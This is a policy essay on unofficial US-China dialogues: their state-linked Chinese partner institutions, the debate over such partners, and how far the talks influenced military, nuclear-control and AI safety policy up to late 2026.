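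Peking University's National School of Development co-organised the economic dialogue in its earlier years. Three of the school's professors were on the Chinese side in July 2019, according to *Track II Right on Track* (BiMBA, Peking University, 2019), but Qin Xiao, who led that side, came from state business. The school still works with the Committee on the healthcare dialogue, and co-hosted its ninth round in Tianjin in July 2025 with the university's Institute for Global Health and Development.

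The economic dialogue has since moved to the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, which belongs to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to the institute, Tu Guangshao, the former city official who led the Chinese delegation in April 2026, used to chair its board. That round was the first in Shanghai since the dialogue began in 2010. Both universities provided the academic setting and many of the experts, while someone from government or state business served as chair.

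The universities have the best claim to some independence, because Chinese delegates to their dialogue approved the January 2019 economic agreement for publication, including its criticism of subsidies and state-owned firms. That evidence is getting old, however. The economists stopped publishing agreements later that year, so the Shanghai institute has never had to accept or reject similar criticism in a published agreement.

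The China-U.S. Green Fund is an odd partner for talks on semiconductors and AI, since it is an investment fund with an environmental name. The digital economy dialogue began in 2019, but the fund has been the Chinese partner only since 2022, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Track II*. The two sides have still written joint texts since the change, including the one from the October 2025 round. Continuity in this series seems to depend more on the returning delegates than on the institution.

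The National Institute for South China Sea Studies has co-sponsored the maritime dialogue since October 2012. It is based in Hainan, the southern province through which Beijing administers its South China Sea claims. Its president, Wu Shicun, led or co-led the Chinese delegation at every round from 2014 to 2024 that the National Committee describes. Qian Lihua, a retired major general who had run the defence ministry's foreign affairs office, joined him as co-chair in 2015, 2016 and January 2017.

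This dialogue clearly carries Chinese government positions to Americans, and the Committee presents that as a benefit. It says that in 2014 the Americans heard "a clear articulation of China's legal claims", which outsiders often understand poorly. In June 2016 the two sides met in New York, about two weeks before an international tribunal ruled on the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. The organisers invited Robert Beckman, a law scholar from Singapore, to offer a different perspective at dinner, so the Chinese delegates did not have an entirely friendly audience. In July 2024 the participants still had "widely divergent perspectives" on what both countries were doing at sea, so if the institute's aim was to persuade the American experts, it had not succeeded.

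The American side of the maritime talks also had an official connection. Peter Dutton, who co-led the delegation in 2014, was a professor at the U.S. Naval War College, which is part of the U.S. Navy.

The China Foundation for Human Rights Development is the partner in the dialogue on law and human rights, where dependence on the state probably limits discussion most. A foundation that regularly condemned China's treatment of dissidents could hardly operate in Beijing, let alone bring judges and justice officials to a meeting. American delegates may still learn a good deal about court procedure or new legislation, but they are less likely to hear the views of Chinese people who have been imprisoned for political reasons.

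### The argument over such partners

Critics say that organisations like CPIFA carry official messages abroad and use hospitality and access to win over influential foreigners. In December 2017, Canada's *Globe and Mail* reported that Beijing had paid for Canadian senators and members of parliament to visit China. Some accounts say CPIFA answers to the United Front Work Department, the Party body responsible for building support among people outside the Party. That would put it outside the foreign ministry's chain of command, though many Chinese bodies do united front work alongside their other duties.

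The National Committee could face a milder version of the same charge because its funding policy lets Chinese hosts cover an American group's local costs. Free hotel stays are unlikely to change anyone's opinion, particularly that of an insurance executive or a retired admiral. Access to senior officials is a stronger inducement. An American who can meet the vice president of China is more valuable to clients, colleagues and officials at home, and may soften public criticism of the people who grant that access. The praise in the *Global Times* is consistent with this concern, but it is a Party newspaper's paraphrase of polite remarks to a host, and it does not show that the visitors gave anyone in Washington different advice afterwards.

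Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was sceptical in May 2026 of plans for an AI channel between the United States and China. He told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought such a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. He was not discussing the National Committee or its partners, but his worry about theft also applies to unofficial talks when company engineers take part. It matters much less for discussions of tariffs or maritime law.

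Defenders reply that trust is not necessary. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank with its own AI dialogue with Tsinghua University, argued in *From Geneva* (2026) that mutual interest, not mutual trust, had sustained those talks. On this view, both governments want to avoid an unintended escalation that AI might cause. That answers Blumenthal's doubt about whether China can be trusted, but not his fear that the Chinese side would take technical secrets home.

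The National Committee defends direct contact with the Chinese government. On 18 February 2025, its leaders held an off-the-record discussion with Foreign Minister Wang Yi on the sidelines of a United Nations meeting. In *NCUSCR Leaders Meet with Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi* (2025), the committee said that frank dialogue between American civic and business leaders and senior Chinese officials "benefits Americans" and creates chances to promote American interests. On that view, a partner's closeness to the government is a reason to choose it, because a purely private Chinese group would be unlikely to get American visitors a meeting with Han Zheng.

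Other American organisers also treat official backing as an asset. The Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum, started a dialogue in June 2013 with the Central Party School, which trains senior Communist officials. The group advertises Xi Jinping's "explicit endorsement" in *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*. But after meeting in Beijing in December 2014, the dialogue did not meet again until November 2023, according to Aspen's list of dates. Xi's approval was evidently not enough to keep it going.

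Unofficial talks on AI often depend on well-connected people from both countries. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), for example, describes the American and Chinese experts in one such series as having close government ties. The important difference is that the Americans can criticize their government more freely. A former American official can attack the president's China policy in a newspaper and still join the next delegation, while a former Chinese official who publicly attacked Xi's policy would probably never travel with a delegation again.

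The defenders therefore have the better case when the purpose is to get a message to Beijing or to learn how officials there think, but their case is weaker when an organiser presents a joint text as the shared judgement of independent experts. If Chinese delegates sign a recommendation, it is safest to assume that Beijing is willing to tolerate it. A joint text is more informative when they sign a criticism of their own government, as the economists did in 2019, because they took a risk by signing it.

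## How far have the dialogues affected official policy?

The National Committee's dialogues give their members access to officials, and at least one American official says the White House used Track II talks to try out ideas on Beijing. There is no good public evidence that a Committee dialogue caused a government decision. Supporters of Track II have a stronger example in AI and nuclear weapons, but other organisers ran the best-documented talks behind it.

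### Four kinds of influence

People who say that a dialogue "influenced policy" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

- **Access to officials.** A dated list of meetings is enough. The security dialogue passes easily: its American members met President Jiang Zemin in Beijing in 2002, and the 2010 delegation met the Pentagon's policy chief and the deputy secretary of state, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. But a minister can receive a delegation and change nothing.
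- **Carrying messages.** An official who sent or received the message has to confirm it, and ideally officials on both sides would.
- **Supplying ideas.** The dialogue must have made the proposal before the government did. The proposal should also be specific enough that officials probably didn't get it elsewhere.
- **Causing a decision.** Someone has to show that the government would otherwise have decided differently or later. That usually takes internal records or candid testimony from the people who decided.

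Scholars of unofficial diplomacy have mostly found the weaker forms of influence on policy. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, concluded that the talks rarely change policy dramatically and do more to shape how participants think. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), however, argued that contacts between Western and Soviet scientists helped change Moscow's positions on nuclear testing and missile defence. Evangelista had access to Soviet archives and interviewed participants. Nobody has comparable access to Chinese records, so the cases below rest mainly on dates, published texts and participants' accounts.

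### The military talks that resumed in 2023

As a White House official, Sarah Beran worked on restarting the military talks that China had suspended in August 2022. She said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that officials "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level and topics of renewed talks, then negotiated through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in California in November 2023.

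This is good evidence that the dialogues carried messages, because it comes from an official who used the channel. On this account, the policy ideas came from the government rather than the outside experts. The experts were useful because they helped the government learn how the Chinese side would react before it made a formal offer that Beijing might refuse.

However, Beran did not name the dialogue, describe the Chinese response or say whether it changed the American offer. She also had a stake in the subject, since she was about to become the Committee's president.

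The Committee's own security dialogue was probably not among the talks she described. The Committee lists no session between May 2021 and 30 October 2023, so the dialogue was inactive for nearly all of the time the military talks were suspended. Thirteen Americans and 16 Chinese then met by video for two days and discussed military cooperation, Taiwan, Korea and other subjects. The Committee says that the participants found the discussion valuable and that it provided "a foundation" for the presidents' meeting in mid-November.

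That claim is hard to accept as it stands. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had already been in Washington the week before to prepare the summit. Beijing had also just dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu. American sanctions on Li had been one of Beijing's reasons for refusing a meeting between the two defence chiefs. The October session may have had the more modest effect of helping each side check what the other expected from the summit. Beran may have had other dialogues in mind, run by the Committee or by someone else.

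In December 2001 the security group studied the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and that year's collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter to find ways to improve communication in a crisis. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The group had worked on the same problem, but after 25 years it would also be hard to trace this memorandum to its discussions.

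### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, made a much stronger causal claim than Beran did. He told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

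The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run the best-documented series on this subject. It began in October 2019, after Brookings approached the Tsinghua centre's chair, a former vice foreign minister, at a conference in Beijing. The two sides had held 14 rounds by August 2026, according to the centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, pays for the series.

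Several participants explained their methods at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, thought these memos were among their most useful work. If each country believes that the other doesn't understand the dangers, each has a reason to rush its own military systems into service. That reason was weaker once both teams had put the dangers in writing.

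The teams then moved to scenarios and war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, avoided saying which country had caused an accident so that neither team had to defend itself. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The topics included accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation and, from the first attempt, the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons.

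For a third project, the teams wrote a glossary because they kept finding that they used the same words differently. The Tsinghua side proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the experts reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's interim report on the series (2024). They published the glossary in August 2024.

Three things connect this work to the Lima statement. The participants discussed AI and nuclear weapons well before the presidents did. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said the two teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. Both teams also included people with military connections. Kahl had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and the Tsinghua team included two retired senior colonels from China's National Defense University, as well as "a few important team members who prefer not to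 be identified."

But the public evidence doesn't show that the talks produced the statement. Kahl said only that the presidents had endorsed a principle that the experts also agreed on. Forrest went further and appeared to credit the glossary for the progress, but Forrest is a donor and so not the best judge of that. The Tsinghua report, published seven months before the Lima meeting, lists the main points of consensus after nine rounds and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Perhaps the subject was too sensitive for a public summary. Xiao Qian, who helped start the series on the Chinese side, said in 2025 that political tension had made progress difficult and to some degree "very limited".

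The United States had also committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so Track II participants did not need to persuade American officials of the principle. If they made a difference, it was probably by convincing Chinese officials that a joint statement was safe to make or that the Americans meant the same thing by "control". Shanahan may know that this happened. Without a Chinese official's account or a record of the drafting, outsiders can reasonably credit the participants with preparatory work, but not with the decision.

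The Committee has a weaker claim to this result. At its security dialogue in Honolulu in March 2024, participants discussed AI in military modernisation, but the Committee's summary doesn't mention nuclear command. Beran helped negotiate the understanding, but she was a government official then, so her role doesn't strengthen the Committee's claim.

### The AI recommendations of 2024 and 2025

The Committee's digital economy dialogue provides a better test because its delegates published their recommendations.

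The official AI talks have been intermittent. The two sides first met in May 2024 and did not meet again under Biden. Ryan Hass, a former White House China official, called that meeting "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue.

AI then came up in trade talks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents and kept chip export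 controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, both governments had agreed to set up this warning channel and hold an AI dialogue in November.

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing understands the agreement the same way, it extends the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons.

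It is less clear whether the AI dialogue itself took place. The Chinese outlet Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on 24 November, and a photo caption in it still described the next session as due that month. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

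The table compares the main AI and cyber recommendations with these events.

| Recommendation | Year | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China should consider an AI safety institute | 2024 | Chinese institutions launched a safety association in February 2025 |
| Continue the official AI talks and add topics | 2024 | No second meeting under Biden; new talks in September 2026 |
| A "zero option": no malware in each other's critical digital infrastructure | 2024 | No agreement reported from the September or November 2026 summits |
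| Official safety talks focused on testing methods | 2025 | Agreed in 2026; Bessent expected an exchange on testing |
| A dialogue of leading labs and safety experts on loss of control | 2025 | Bessent raised runaway AI agents officially; no such expert dialogue reported |
| No cyberattacks on AI data centres | 2025 | No agreement reported from the September or November 2026 summits |
| Consider a separate Track II dialogue on AI | 2025 | Not among the Committee's eight series in 2026 |

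The dialogues' recommendations match official policy most closely on AI testing. In October 2025 the delegates urged both governments to begin talks on AI safety "with a focus on interoperable evaluation and testing methods", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Thirteen months later, at the Committee's gala, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The delegates' proposal came first and used similar wording, so the dialogue may well have helped make the idea familiar to both governments.

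The Chinese safety institute matches the delegates' agreement less closely. Research bodies including Tsinghua launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, though "safety institute" might suggest a new government body. The delegates had met only four months before the launch, and the public file of their agreement is dated a month after it. Officials could have seen a draft sooner, but Chinese institutions had probably been planning the association for some time.

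The governments took up the subject of losing control of AI, but not in the kind of forum the delegates had proposed. Bessent said in September that the official talks would cover AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The delegates had wanted leading labs and safety experts to discuss the danger in a forum "not subject to bilateral pressures". The governments instead held their September discussion within a trade negotiation, where such pressures are hard to avoid.

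The two proposals on cyberattacks were the most ambitious. The 2024 delegates argued that a complete ban on planting malware would be easier to verify than a partial one, and they cited the Cold War treaty that eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The comparison is not very convincing, because inspectors can count missiles and watch factories, but a government that lets foreign inspectors search its power grid for malware would also show them its weak points. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cyber specialist in the Brookings series, said that states accuse each other of breaking rules in cyberspace partly because they struggle to verify behaviour there.

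### Why a match in time is weak evidence

Several groups were giving the two governments similar advice. CPIFA had its own AI dialogue, and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told NPR that she had joined several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. If five groups recommend safety talks and the governments then hold them, each group can claim credit, but the timing doesn't show which of them, if any, influenced the decision.

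Advice may also match policy because dialogue participants and officials are reacting to the same events. AI systems became much better at hacking during 2026, and officials in both countries could see the danger without reading a Track II agreement. In July, Hass said that AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were among the issues that seemed to concern the governments most.

An outcome that matches a dialogue's recommendation may not have resulted from it. In December 2023 the digital economy delegates recommended that experts from both countries write a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Brookings and Tsinghua published one eight months later, but their working group was already active in September 2023, three months before the recommendation.

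The same December text urged the governments to begin their AI talks before an international summit in May 2024. The talks began about a week before the summit, but the presidents had agreed to them before the delegates met.

Stronger evidence of influence would be governments adopting a proposal that only one group had made, and the Committee's record is weakest there. Governments seem to have adopted mostly general recommendations, such as talking about safety, while the distinctive ones on malware and data centres have produced no public results. The incident channel, the most concrete official result, does not appear in the dialogue's 2023, 2024 or 2025 texts. The Tsinghua report of April 2024 came somewhat closer with its plan to study crisis control and emergency response for military AI.

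There is some evidence that Chinese commentators consult Track II participants. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with core participants in Track II talks, among others. It lists three topics for the November U.S.-China meeting on AI: how to define serious AI risks, what incidents to report and how fast, and how to involve more countries. It does not say which topics came from the Track II participants, and it also quotes someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, so the topics could have come from other sources.

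### Advice that governments ignored

Some recommendations clearly failed. One, in the December 2023 text, was that both governments avoid restricting exports of AI chips on national security grounds. The United States kept its restrictions, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit the Commerce Department tightened them again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The United States does license some less advanced chips for sale to China. That resembles the permit system the delegates suggested in 2025, but Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of these chips.

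The delegates have also repeatedly asked both governments to define what they mean by "national security" when they impose restrictions. The 2024 agreement notes that earlier agreements made the same request, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and the 2025 delegates made a similar one. Neither government has much reason to comply, because a vague definition lets it restrict whatever it later decides is dangerous.

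Both the 2024 and 2025 texts also urged the two countries to support international governance of AI. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a separate economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR that Track II talks need some government support to work and cannot fill a "vacuum" in leadership. He thinks they can "buy time" and prepare for later negotiations but can't solve the largest problems. His doubts are more persuasive because, as a participant, he has reason to speak well of such talks.

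Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters even if it starts small, because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". The events of 2026 fit this view. Experts had been meeting for years, but governments returned to AI talks only after the two presidents told them to. Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

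R. David Edelman, a former American official and a participant in the Brookings series, accepts that Track II participants will never have more access than the government's own negotiators. But he thinks they can offer better ideas, because officials rarely have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours. Governments can also deny any connection with an idea that fails. This deniability makes success hard to prove, since an official who borrows a proposal need not say where it came from.
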